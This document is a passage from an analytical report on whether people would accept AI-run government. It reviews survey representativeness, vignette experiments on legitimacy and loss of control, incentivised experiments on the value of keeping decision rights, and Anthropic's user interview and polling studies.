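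A skewed sample does not always distort the overall result by much. Suppose, for illustration, that 45% of people under 35 and 30% of everyone else agree that AI could make better decisions. Overall agreement would be 36% in a population where 40% are under 35. It would be 40% in a sample like that of the ninth Global Dialogue, where 67% of participants were under 35. In this example, the skew toward younger people adds four points, which is not enough to turn a small minority into a majority.

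Participants in the Global Dialogues differ from the world's population in more than age. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026) measures the mismatch for the first seven rounds, as part of the same organisation's broader effort to track its samples. The score is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the sample and its share of the population. If a population is half urban and half rural but a sample is 80% urban, the score is 1 − ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.7.

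When Hadfield divided people by country, sex and age together, the Global Dialogues scored 0.34 on average. A sample of 1,000 could realistically score at most about 0.79, because there are too many groups to fill each one in the right proportion. The balance between men and women was almost perfect, so the low score comes mainly from how the sample is spread across countries and ages.

Weighting can correct for such a mismatch, but it makes the results less precise. In the example with the urban sample, each rural answer has to count four times as much as an urban one, so 1,000 respondents provide only as much information as 640 chosen in the right proportions. For the Global Dialogues, Hadfield calculates that an average round of 1,075 people provides only as much information as about 189. At that size, a result near 37% has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way.

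Large surveys with random sampling don't always represent the world better, because they can represent the countries they cover well and still leave out much of humanity. The World Values Survey scored only 0.195 on the same measure because it covered fewer countries in each round, even though its far larger samples each had an effective size of about 5,700 people.

Weighting also does not fix the usual problem with opt-in panels, which is that people who join them may differ from people who don't. The Global Dialogues recruit through Prolific and reach only people with reliable internet access. A 60-year-old Kenyan woman who takes online surveys may know chatbots far better than her neighbours do, and giving her answer more weight does not make it more like theirs.

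## Survey experiments that vary how much a government relies on AI

Polls about AI government differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference changed the answers. Vignette experiments make this easier by randomly assigning people to read versions of the same description that vary how much the government relies on AI.

Many of these experiments measure perceived legitimacy, which political scientists divide into three parts. *Input legitimacy* depends on how much say the people affected have in a decision, whether by voting, arguing about it or influencing it in some other way. *Throughput legitimacy* depends on whether the process officials use to turn people's views into a decision is fair, open and accountable. *Output legitimacy* depends on how good the result is.

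Suppose a town has to choose a site for a clinic. A referendum gives the choice high input legitimacy, even if the voters pick a site that no bus reaches. An unelected planning officer can still run a fair process by publishing her criteria and answering every objection. A mayor who tosses a coin may happen to put the clinic where the patients live, in which case only the output is good.

The moral case for AI rule is mostly about output, such as lives saved and money better spent, while Danaher's worry about algocracy also concerns participation and understanding. Public acceptance depends partly on whether people believe an AI produces good results, and whether those results make up for the participation and understanding they think they lose.

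### An EU budget set by an algorithm

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, tested all three parts together. In April 2019, 572 people in Germany read a text of about 250 words on the European Union's annual budget of €160 billion, with a pie chart showing how the EU divides the money. Only the account of who draws up the budget varied between participants.

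- *Politicians.* The European Commission drafts a budget, and the member states' governments and the European Parliament debate it, negotiate and make changes. This is the present procedure.
- *Algorithm.* An AI calculates the best distribution from economic and administrative data within a few hours. The EU's Court of Auditors checks the result, and two members of the Commission sign it.
- *Algorithm and politicians.* The AI makes the same calculation, but the EU's political institutions then debate its proposal and can change it.

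Respondents rated the procedure on five-point scales. For input legitimacy, they rated whether people like them could voice opinions and influence the process, and for throughput legitimacy, whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. Starke and Lünich measured output legitimacy in two ways, by asking whether the process could achieve goals such as protecting the environment and whether respondents accepted the decision. The table shows how far each AI version differed from the politicians' version.

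| Part of legitimacy | Algorithm | Algorithm and politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Input | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Throughput | −0.35 | −0.07 (could be chance) |
| Output: achieving the EU's goals | −0.22 | −0.08 (could be chance) |
| Output: accepting the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 (could be chance) |

The algorithm scored worse than the politicians on every measure, and worst on input. Starke and Lünich had expected it to score better than the politicians on output, because earlier studies had found that people often rate algorithms' decisions as fairer. It scored worse there too, even though the budget was identical.

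People therefore seem to judge a result partly by who produced it. This can be reasonable, because nobody can tell from a pie chart whether a budget will protect the environment, and someone who trusts the negotiators more than the computer has a reason to expect more from the negotiators' budget. But it would make it harder for an AI government to win people over by its results, at least until the results are too obvious to dispute.

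When politicians made the final decision, only input legitimacy fell. Respondents had clearly noticed the AI, since they rated how automated this procedure was at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 4.52 for the one without a political debate and 2.11 for the present one. They still considered it about as fair as the present procedure and were as willing to accept its result. But each group had only about 190 people, so the experiment could have missed a drop of up to a quarter of a point in throughput legitimacy.

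Oddly, people felt they had less say even though politicians could rewrite everything the AI proposed. Perhaps they thought that whoever writes the first draft sets the terms of the debate. They also rated their input under the present procedure very low, at an average of 1.90 out of 5. Hardly anyone believed that people like them had much influence on the EU budget, so there was little for an AI to take away. People might feel a much greater loss of influence if an AI replaced a town council whose members they know and can telephone.

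The version with the algorithm also described something milder than permanent AI rule. Two commissioners still had to sign the budget, so the arrangement formally counts as only advice on the scale of delegation, and the description didn't suggest that the EU couldn't return to its old procedure. The respondents were unpaid volunteers from an opt-in panel, and 59% had a university-level education. Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups fair, but other Germans might have reacted differently to the same descriptions.

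### Faster services and lost control

In the EU experiment, respondents learned almost nothing about the algorithm's possible benefits. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) described such benefits in detail, then added drawbacks for some respondents. Their experiment is the most direct test of whether promised benefits can offset a sense of lost control.

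The experiments are based on principal–agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to study what happens when one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) that it cannot fully supervise. The theory suggests three problems for a government that gives its work to an AI. People may be unable to understand and check how the AI decides (*assessability*), the government may find it hard to take the work back once the human experts have gone (*dependency*), and people may be unable to challenge a decision that seems wrong (*contestability*).

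The researchers recruited a British sample through Prolific that resembled the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each of the 1,198 people in the analysis read three descriptions, one each about tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions, which gave 3,594 sets of answers. For each topic, a respondent read one of five versions, chosen at random. The five tax versions were as follows.

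- *Human.* Officials check tax returns largely by hand. The work is tedious, they sometimes make mistakes, and refunds can take a long time.
- *Benefits.* An AI checks each return in seconds and catches typing errors. Refunds arrive much faster, and the tax office costs less to run.
- *Benefits and dependency.* The gains are the same, but the tax office has laid off many of its auditors. When the AI made systematic errors with self-employed people's returns, the office lacked the expertise to find the cause, and it could hardly go back to human checking.
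- *Benefits and contestability.* An official has to sign every assessment, but the remaining staff approve most of them without looking. The AI also carries out the first review of any objection, and a taxpayer has a right to a human review only after filing a lawsuit.
- *Benefits and assessability.* Nobody knows what criteria the AI uses. The manufacturer refuses to disclose them, and critics warn that it could favour wealthy taxpayers.

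After each description, respondents used seven-point scales to answer two questions on trust in government and two on loss of control, including whether "we are losing control over the important decisions of government". In the human version, trust averaged 3.21 and the sense of lost control 4.14. The table shows the changes from those averages. Its last column gives the change in lost control in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary.

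| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control | Lost control, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | +0.51 | +0.36 | 0.25 |
| Benefits and dependency | −0.51 | +1.29 | 0.89 |
| Benefits and contestability | −0.45 | +1.22 | 0.84 |
| Benefits and assessability | −0.55 | +1.29 | 0.88 |

Reading about the benefits raised trust by half a point, but it also made people feel less in control, even though the description mentioned no drawbacks. In a pre-test, 301 other people rated how much they agreed that the government could no longer function effectively without AI. Reading only about the benefits raised agreement by 0.81 points, and reading an explicit description of the dependency raised it by 1.57. People seem to infer much of the dependence for themselves, which may explain why they felt less in control.

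Adding any one of the drawbacks to the benefits lowered trust by about a full point, roughly twice as much as the benefits had raised it, and left it about half a point below the human version. In the dependency version, 82% of answers were on the "losing control" side of the scale.

Wuttke and colleagues also asked whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount. In the human version, 45% wanted more, compared with 23% in the version with the benefits. Respondents who had just read that AI checks every tax return may have thought that was enough, so the lower figure probably doesn't mean that the benefits put people off. In the three versions with a drawback, between 66% and 71% wanted less.

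The researchers call the effects robust in every policy area, but the welfare results are weaker than the others. In the human version of the welfare case, applicants usually wait four to six weeks and some suffer hardship as a result, while with AI, simple cases often take a day. The benefits raised trust by 0.67 points for welfare, compared with 0.41 for tax and 0.38 for bail. When respondents also read about dependency or contestability, trust was only 0.24 or 0.20 points lower than in the human version, and both differences could be due to chance.

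This hints that a large enough improvement can offset the effect of some drawbacks on trust, but the three cases differ in too many other ways to be sure. The improvement did not restore the feeling of control. In all three welfare versions with a drawback, the sense of lost control was more than a point higher than in the human version.

The drawbacks were described in loaded language. In the dependency version, the tax office was "at the mercy of the AI system", and in the contestability version it had become "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Respondents also read about real errors, layoffs and suspected favouritism, so those who lost trust may have been reacting more to bad decisions than to the difficulty of reversing them. For a cleaner test, researchers could describe a tax office that can no longer manage without its AI, where the AI has made no serious mistakes in ten years.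 That would be close to the case of Maria, the baker whose town depends on an AI that has never harmed her.

Some of the questions also resembled the descriptions. Respondents in the contestability version read that an "anonymous machine" really makes the most important tax decisions, and then had to say whether "anonymous forces" make decisions that affect their lives. Some of the increase in that version may therefore reflect only what they had just read. The version with benefits alone did not include this wording, so its smaller effect of 0.36 is better evidence that AI itself makes people feel less in control.

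### How much weight an AI should have

Officials could also combine human and AI judgements by giving each a fixed weight. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis on software agents that represent citizens' political preferences, cites a study in which more than 60% of people approved of a model that gave AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%.

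*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and colleagues, 2024) reports three separate surveys of people in the UK. Respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and they preferred it to advise these people instead of deciding by itself. Approval therefore depends on AI keeping a lesser role. But the 60% figure applies to a single division of weight, so it can't show whether support falls gradually as the AI's share grows or drops sharply at some point, such as when the AI could outvote everyone else.

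A weight of 25% can also mean very different amounts of power. Suppose politicians have 75 votes and the AI has 25, which it casts as a block. If the politicians reject a proposal by 45 votes to 30 and the AI supports it, the proposal passes by 55 to 45. More than two thirds of the politicians would have to oppose the AI to outvote it. The AI has much less power if the weight is used to average its recommendation with the politicians' choice. If the politicians want to spend €100 million on roads and the AI recommends €120 million, the government spends €105 million. Someone who approves of the second arrangement could reasonably object to the first.

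Haesevoets and colleagues found that people thought AI contributed less to legitimacy than any human group. They saw its contribution, like that of human experts, more in the results than in who has a say or how the process works. This fits the EU experiment, where the algorithm's smallest loss was on achieving goals and its largest was on input. People seem to regard AI as a kind of expert, and few democracies leave all decisions to experts.

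Respondents also thought AI more suitable for decisions that are not ideologically charged. They might accept AI deciding which bridge to repair first, for example, but not how heavily to tax the rich. An AI that managed a whole society, as in the pollster's invented country, would have to set taxes and divide the health budget, which are among the decisions that people with different politics argue about most. These results suggest that they are also among the decisions people least want AI to make.

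### Separating the ruler from the results

To find out whether good results can make people accept an AI government, an experimenter has to vary the results and the decision-maker independently. Starke and Lünich varied the decision-maker but kept the budget the same. Wuttke and colleagues varied both at once, because they described every AI system as bringing improvements and stressed the shortcomings of the human versions, such as slow refunds or inconsistent bail decisions. No participant read about a tax office that had hired enough people to pay refunds within days. Such an office might have raised trust by half a point too, perhaps without making people feel less in control.

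A full test needs at least four versions. The following figures are invented, but they show what researchers could learn from it.

| Share willing to live in the country | Incomes stay the same | Incomes double |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament decides | 70% | 80% |
| AI decides | 20% | 55% |

In this example, doubling incomes raises acceptance by 10 points under parliament and by 35 under the AI. A pollster who compared only the rich country run by AI (55%) with the present one (70%) would correctly report that people prefer to stay as they are, but would miss how many people the prosperity had won over and that the same prosperity under parliament was more popular still. If doubling incomes had added 10 points in both cases, 30% would accept the AI, and we could conclude that people like money whoever governs but that it doesn't reconcile them to the ruler.

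A conjoint experiment could go further by varying the size of the income gain and whether voters can remove the AI. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, used this method in the UK to study how people feel about AI that processes applications for immigration visas and parking permits. Processing applications means applying rules that someone else has made, so people may feel differently about an AI that makes the rules. Researchers could use the same method to ask about an AI that sets taxes.

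People may also accept a decision for reasons other than good results. A democracy depends on the losers of a vote accepting the result, which political scientists call losers' consent. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, reports an experiment with 181 people that tested a system in which an AI interviews participants about their personal experiences of a policy issue. A visual display then shows those experiences alongside the level of support the system predicts for the policy. Everyone faced decisions that went against their preferences, but those who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate and reported more trust and a better understanding of other people's views.

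The AI here collected and presented what people said, so the result is not evidence that they would accept a decision made by the AI. It is also unclear how much the AI mattered, since human interviewers might have gathered equally moving stories. The result does suggest that an AI can raise legitimacy from the input side, by letting people hear one another, even when the outcome disappoints them. This benefit would be lost if an AI replaced the discussion.

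### From reading about a system to living under it

Because vignette experiments assign descriptions at random, we can be confident that reading about dependency made people feel less in control. But respondents only read descriptions and answered questions moments later, and none of them received a faster refund or lost an appeal. In Wuttke and colleagues' experiment, half the respondents finished the whole survey, including all three descriptions, in 6.5 minutes or less.

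People who lived under such a system could come to like it more or less than these answers suggest. They might get used to it and then favour it because of status-quo bias. But a mother whose benefits the AI had wrongly stopped might object far more strongly than anyone who had only imagined it.

Respondents had to take the description of a broken appeals process as fact. Outside a survey, people would also hear the government's side, as it would deny the problem or try to fix it. None of the versions included a remedy, such as the right to have a human official review a decision within a week. Adding one would be a simple way to test whether people object to the AI itself or to having no way to correct it.

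Wuttke and colleagues suspect that AI in government could lead to what they call "failure by success". At first, efficient services win support, so governments use more AI. Later, people notice how dependent the state has become, and their trust falls. The experiment shows that people lose trust when told about the dependence. But because each person read about a finished system rather than seeing one develop, it can't show that they would notice the dependence unprompted, or still care about it after years of good service. Researchers could test this by surveying the same people before and after their local tax office adopted AI, and comparing them with people in areas that adopted it later.

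The benefits in these experiments are also much smaller than those of AI-managed prosperity. They include quicker tax refunds, shorter waits for welfare payments and more consistent bail decisions. Someone who would not give up control for a tax refund three weeks early might still give it up for a cure for her cancer.

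## Experiments in which giving up control costs or earns money

Survey respondents lose nothing by rejecting an AI government, but in experiments with real payments, people may earn less if they insist on deciding for themselves or leave a decision to the wrong party. Researchers can use these losses to estimate how much people would pay to keep control.

### What people pay to bet on themselves

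Suppose Anna and Ben are about to take different quizzes. Anna can choose a bet that pays $20 if she gets one of her questions right, or a bet that pays $20 if Ben gets one of his right. She thinks she has a 50% chance and Ben has a 56% chance, so she expects to earn $10 on average by betting on herself and $11.20 by betting on Ben. If she still bets on herself, her control premium for this choice is the $1.20 in expected earnings she gives up.

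If Anna really has only a 40% chance, her bet is worth $8 and she loses $3.20 by choosing it. Of that loss, $1.20 is a control premium and $2 comes from overconfidence.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, offered participants bets like Anna's. Based on their own estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices if they had cared only about money. They actually did so in 64.9%. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

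According to an earlier draft, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), most of the 108 participants were students at the University of Delaware. In the main version of the experiment, before learning about the bets, each participant looked at ten of their own questions and ten of a partner's for 15 seconds each, and estimated the chance of a right answer to each. Accurate estimates could earn them money. They then made ten choices between a bet on themselves and a bet on the partner, seeing only the two estimates and not the questions.

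To put a price on control, the researchers estimated when each person would switch from betting on themselves to betting on their partner. If Anna bets on herself when she is 6 points behind Ben but on Ben when she is 10 points behind, the researchers place her switching point halfway, at 8 points, which is worth $1.60 on a $20 bet. By this method the average premium was $1.19. The method can overstate the premium, because someone who bets on herself in a tie and on her partner when she is 20 points behind would have a premium of $2 even though she has never given up any money. When the researchers set the premium at zero for everyone who had never knowingly given up money, the average fell to $0.62.

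Hardly anyone was close to that average. Of the 69 people whose choices followed a consistent pattern, 45 had no premium by the stricter count, 6 gave up money to avoid relying on themselves, and 18 gave up money to stay in control. The premium among those 18 averaged $3.02. If attitudes to AI rule are distributed in a similar way, average reluctance could be modest even though a minority would need a very large gain before they gave up control.

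The draft also reports a smaller gap than the published paper. In the draft, people bet on themselves in 59.9% of choices, compared with the 56.3% implied by the estimates. The gap is in the same direction in both versions, but the difference between them is a reason not to rely on its exact size.

People might prefer their own bet simply because they know less about their partner. To test this, the researchers told some participants the partner's own estimate of his chances, and told others both that estimate and his score on an earlier quiz. The average person's premium did not shrink with better information. But each of these groups had fewer than 30 people, and in the best-informed group a few participants bet on their partner so often that the premium almost vanished when everyone's choices were pooled. This is weak evidence that publishing an AI's track record would not by itself remove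 the wish to stay in control.

Relying on one's own quiz answer is a little different from holding a right to decide. Bartling, Fehr and Herz studied the right itself in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). A decision right has instrumental value when it helps its holder get a better result, as when a manager checks every contract because she catches mistakes. It has intrinsic value if she would accept a lower profit to keep checking them herself, even though her deputy is just as careful. *Don't patronize me!*, an article on the "preference for authorship", cites Bartling and colleagues and the quiz experiment as evidence that people want to keep control even when it costs them money.

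The same article cites an experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel in which people disliked having others affect their payoff. Someone who resents Ben's influence over her earnings might not mind a program's, or might mind it more if she thinks of the company that made it. Pride in one's own answers is a separate motive and should matter equally whether the alternative is Ben or a machine. Researchers could measure the effect of replacing a person with an AI by offering everyone the same odds and telling half of them that their partner is an AI. If the average premium were $1 with a human partner and $1.50 with an AI, only 50 cents of the $1.50 would be resistance to AI.

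### Algorithm aversion and a small power to adjust

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported experiments in which people could tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's. Those who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than people, because they had seen it make mistakes. The researchers called this algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human who performs equally well. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation. Their participants gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

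More recent work suggests that the two findings depend partly on how researchers ask. In 2024 Logg and Rachel Schlund attributed much of the contradiction to the difference between hypothetical questions and real judgements. In 2023 Mark Himmelstein and David Budescu found that people who said they preferred human advice did not necessarily use it more. The surveys on AI government are entirely hypothetical, so both results are a reason for caution about them.

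Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey also found that people who refuse a better algorithm will often accept it if they can change the result slightly, and that they care much less about how large a change they can make.

If parliament could change each item in an AI's proposed national budget by up to 2%, many people who would reject a budget that nobody could change might accept it. Such small changes would do little harm to a good budget, but they would not protect anyone from a bad one. The forecasting experiments suggest that people may be satisfied with a right that gives them very little protection, so their acceptance is poor evidence that they have kept enough control.

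A forecast also turns out right or wrong, whereas there is no correct answer to how much a rich person should pay towards a poor person's pension.

### An algorithm that redistributes earnings

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) asked people to choose who should make this kind of decision about their money. They recruited 212 participants through the University of Hamburg, 98% of them students. Twenty served as human decision-makers, and the other 192 played the game.

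Each player earned tokens through luck in a coin toss, effort in counting zeros in a grid, and talent in solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. The computer then paired the players and showed both what each had earned. A human or an algorithm would decide whether to leave each kind of token where it was, split it evenly or give it all to one player. Both players said which decider they wanted, and if they disagreed, chance determined whose choice counted. They did this six times with different partners, and one of the six rounds determined their pay.

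The human was another participant, who was paid a flat €10 and told to be fair. The algorithm chose each option with a probability equal to the share of respondents who favored it in an earlier survey of 506 people in Britain and Germany. When one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, for instance, about 76% of respondents would have left the tokens alone and 22% would have split them.

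Chugunova and Luhan expected players to prefer an algorithm to a human decision-maker because it would be impartial, so in some sessions they gave the human a possible reason for bias. Everyone had picked a favourite from two paintings, and in those sessions the human could see who had picked the same one. Players chose the algorithm in 63.9% of cases when the human had this information and in 63.3% when the human did not. Fear of a biased human therefore doesn't seem to explain the preference, although a shared taste in paintings is a weaker reason for bias than race or party.

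After the six rounds, players saw every decision and rated how happy they were with it and how fair they considered it, both on seven-point scales. For the same outcome, they rated a human's decision about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's on both scales. Getting the decision-maker they had asked for made no difference to their ratings.

These two results are compatible because players made all their choices before seeing any decisions, and they may have expected better decisions from the algorithm than it made. The algorithm drew its answer for each kind of token separately, so it sometimes split what a player had earned by effort but let the winner of the coin toss keep everything. No common principle of fairness supports that combination. About 13% of the algorithm's decisions were inconsistent in this way, compared with 3% of the humans' decisions, and players rated inconsistent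 decisions 1.4 points less fair.

Chugunova and Luhan think that a more consistent algorithm would probably overcome the lower satisfaction. I doubt it would be enough. Their estimate of the quarter-point advantage for humans already adjusts for inconsistency, so the advantage would remain if both sides were equally consistent. An algorithm that was always consistent would gain only about 0.04 points in average fairness over humans who make inconsistent decisions 3% of the time.

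The advantage is uncertain, however, because when the researchers added groups who had no choice of decision-maker, the difference in fairness fell to about 0.12 points and could have been due to chance. Public Choice (2025), which published the article, later printed a correction. Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* went well beyond the data in saying that readers would be "much happier" if humans made such decisions. The experiment involved no major life decisions, and players earned an average of €8.72 for 45 minutes.

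It is also unclear how far the 64% reflects trust in machines. The researchers told players that the algorithm used the views of several hundred people, while the human was a single stranger. Players who wanted ordinary opinion to settle the matter therefore had a good reason to choose the algorithm. However, players who disliked risk were no more likely than others to avoid the stranger, which is some evidence against this explanation. A clearer test would have players choose between a human and an algorithm that both apply the same survey results.

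Players also could not keep the decision for themselves, so the game shows only which ruler people prefer when they must have one. A majority favoured the algorithm. In the ninth Global Dialogue, which did let participants choose to keep the decision, only 3.7% most wanted an AI to handle community decisions.

### A redistribution rule that players voted for

The algorithm in *Ruled by robots* copied existing opinions about fairness. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to find a rule that people would vote for, without telling it what was fair. Most of the researchers worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

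In their game, four players receive coins at the start of each round. One player always gets ten and the others get ten or fewer. Each player decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% before a referee divides it among the players. If the referee always divides the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back, so everyone is tempted to keep their coins and benefit from the others' contributions.

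Suppose a rich player has ten coins and puts in five, while three poorer players have four coins each and put in all four. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. It can be divided under three familiar principles, as follows.

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
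| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The researchers recorded thousands of people playing the game and trained simulated players to imitate them. The AI then tried out rules on these simulated players over roughly ten million games and adjusted its rule to win more of their votes. Finally, real people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a last set of rounds for additional money.

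| Alternative to the AI's rule | Share voting for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated players who maximise their own earnings | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The winning rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. In the most unequal versions of the game, however, it received 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, too close to half to show a preference for either.

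The human referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. They rewarded poorer players too little for being generous with what they had. The experiment compares the AI fairly with ordinary people, but an experienced tax official might have done better than these referees, and the AI had practised on far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime.

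The result supports the argument that an AI could make better decisions about other people's money, at least by those people's own standards. It doesn't show that they would accept an AI as the decision-maker, because players voted based on the results and knew the referees only as "A" and "B". In the experiment on the EU budget, respondents rated identical results lower when an algorithm was responsible. Combining the two designs would show how much of the AI's lead in the coin game remains when players know which referee is the AI.

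One can also object that governing involves more than sharing out coins. The referee in this game had a single task, and the designers had already settled who belonged to the group, what counted as a contribution and how fast the fund grew. A government has to settle such matters itself, often among people who disagree about what they want, and enforce its decisions on people who hide their income or refuse to pay. Koster and colleagues agree that their results do not support "AI government", and they present their method as a way to design policies that elected representatives would then carry out.

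The objection limits the result, but the result is still relevant because taxing people and paying for common projects is a large part of what governments do. It seems more important to me that nobody had to hand over any power to benefit from the AI's discovery. The rule doesn't depend on earlier rounds, so a chart can show the payments it makes for any set of contributions. A parliament could read the chart, debate it and pass it as a law. The AI would then only be giving advice, which is the lowest level of delegation, but people would get much of the benefit they might expect from a higher level. This approach would not work for decisions that change every day or depend on more information than a chart can hold.

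Poorer players are also the majority in every unequal version of the coin game, and an AI that seeks votes could learn to serve a majority at a minority's expense. Koster and colleagues raise this danger and suggest building in protections, as constitutions do. In their game, the rule trained on simulated money-maximisers neglected the rich player, who soon stopped contributing, and this left the poorer players worse off too. The rich player has some protection because the others need his contributions, but a minority with nothing the majority needs would lack it.

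### Voting to let an AI score the group

Bai, Wei and Xue (2023), in *Endogenous AI-tocracy*, registered an experiment at Wuhan University in which groups vote on whether to have an AI, which players in the coin game could not do. Each group again has four players, who choose how many tokens to keep and how many to put in a common fund. The AI gives each player a public score for how much they contribute, based on what it learned from the scores that earlier participants gave one another. In one version the score is only information, while in the other players lose money when they score below the maximum.

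Before play begins, everyone votes on whether to adopt the scoring, and one randomly chosen member's vote decides. They vote again after ten of the twenty rounds. The researchers planned to recruit 160 people for this part. The registry entry, last updated in September 2024, marks the study as completed but lists no paper or data.

The second vote is the most useful part of the design because it would show whether people who have briefly lived under the system want to keep it. Comparing the two versions would also show how much support falls when the AI can take money from people who voted for it. A vote in favour would still be ambiguous, since groups choose between AI scoring and no scoring. Some may want any referee who can stop others from keeping their tokens, and would vote for a human one just as readily. To distinguish support for AI scoring from support for any referee, the researchers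 would need to offer some groups a vote on scoring by their fellow players.

### What short sessions can show about permanent control

These prices may not apply to AI-managed prosperity. If people would give up at most 15% of their earnings to stay in control there too, someone earning $40,000 a year would pay up to $6,000 to keep a human government, and would readily accept rule by an AI that doubled her income.

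The 15% figure is no guide to what people would accept from an AI government, because it could be too low or too high and nobody knows by how much. It could be too low because the premium in the quiz experiment was for control over one bet, and a person who would pay a dollar for that might demand far more for giving up every public decision for life. It could be too high because Anna alone decides her quiz answer, while a voter has one vote among millions. People who enjoy backing themselves when it costs a dollar may also stop enjoying it when it costs thousands.

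Small experiments can establish that a motive exists. Some people knowingly gave up money to rely on themselves, and most players chose to have an algorithm rather than a stranger divide their earnings. Neither result depends on large sums. Higher stakes or a longer period under the same decision-maker could weaken or strengthen both.

Permanently giving up control is harder to study, but researchers could test a small version of it. Suppose participants have to make twenty forecasts and can hand them all to an algorithm under one of two contracts. The first pays £10 on average and lets them take the job back at any time. The second pays £12 on average but is irreversible. Someone who chooses the first contract gives up an average of £2 for the right to change her mind. By varying the extra payment, researchers could find out how much that right is worth to each person, and whether it is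 worth more when an AI makes the forecasts than when a human does.

This would measure, in money, how differently people value replaceable and permanent delegation, which none of the experiments above has done. But the binding contract would last only until the end of the session. Participants would then go home with their skills intact and continue to make their own decisions.

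## What people already hand over to AI systems in use

Outside the laboratory, people already leave some decisions to AI systems and keep doing so for months or years. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users. If people mind giving up control as much as they tell pollsters, their reluctance should show in how they use these systems. The largest studies of this come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the results because it was studying its own product. People have also given a few AI systems political roles, as a minister or as candidates.

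### What Claude users hope for and fear

During one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude that asked set questions and followed up on the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers interviews with 80,508 people in 159 countries. The interviewer asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and Claude then sorted each answer into one main category.

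| What people most wanted | Share |
|---|---|
| To do better, more valuable work | 18.8% |
| Personal growth or wellbeing | 13.7% |
| Help with organising their lives | 13.5% |
| More free time | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Solutions to society's problems | 9.4% |
| To build a business | 8.7% |
| To learn | 8.4% |
| To make creative work | 5.6% |

Most of these wishes are for help with a life that the person still directs. Some people who wanted to solve society's problems hoped that AI would repair broken institutions, but no category consists of people who wanted AI to govern. This is only weak evidence that few users want AI to govern, because people who are asked what AI would do "for you" tend to think about their own lives.

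When the interviewer asked how AI could develop in ways that went against their values, 21.9% of interviewees raised a loss of human autonomy. This category covers AI making decisions without oversight, people becoming passive, and pressure to adopt AI. Only unreliability (26.7%) and damage to jobs and the economy (22.3%) came up more often. One student in Japan said of the interview itself that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion". Some of the other 78% may also have worried about autonomy, since people who answer an open question mention only what comes to mind.

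Anthropic stresses that hope and fear occur in the same person, and measured this for five pairs of benefits and harms. The link was strongest for emotional support. Of every 100 people, 16 described emotional support as a benefit, 12 described emotional dependence as a harm, and 22 mentioned at least one of the two. About 6 must therefore have mentioned both, compared with about 2 if the two were unrelated. But even for this pair, most people who mentioned the benefit (about 10 of the 16) did not mention the harm.

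Some of the overlap may come from talkative people, who mention more of everything. Anthropic replies that the interview format should then have produced a similar overlap in every pair, but people mentioned both sides 1.6 to 3 times as often as chance would predict, depending on the pair. This is a fair point about the differences between pairs, but talkativeness could still explain the overlap common to all five. Autonomy was not one of the five pairs, so these figures don't measure how many of the people who fear losing it also want AI to do more for them.

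Another pair concerned decisions. Among interviewees, 22% were excited about AI helping them decide well, while 37% complained that its errors get in the way, and most of those who complained had seen such errors themselves. Nearly half of lawyers had seen them, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of real benefits. In Dietvorst's forecasting experiments, by contrast, people who saw an algorithm make mistakes tended to abandon it. The lawyers may have learned when to trust the AI and when to check it, but the sample was also unlikely to include anyone who had given up on Claude.

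That limitation applies to all of the interviews. Anthropic was studying its own users, who had already found Claude useful enough to keep using. The interviewer asked about hopes before fears, and people gave their opinions of AI to the product itself.

### Americans who worry about dependence

A second survey included people who don't use AI. Anthropic (2026) commissioned the polling company YouGov to question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. YouGov drew the sample from an online panel and weighted it to match the population. Of the respondents, 64% worried about job loss and 56% about cognitive dependency, which means relying on AI so much that people can no longer think for themselves.

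Among the Claude users, only 16.3% raised a similar worry about losing mental skills. Much of the difference is probably because the Claude users had to think of their own concerns, while the Americans went through a list of 20 possible harms. The 56% also includes everyone who was at least somewhat worried.

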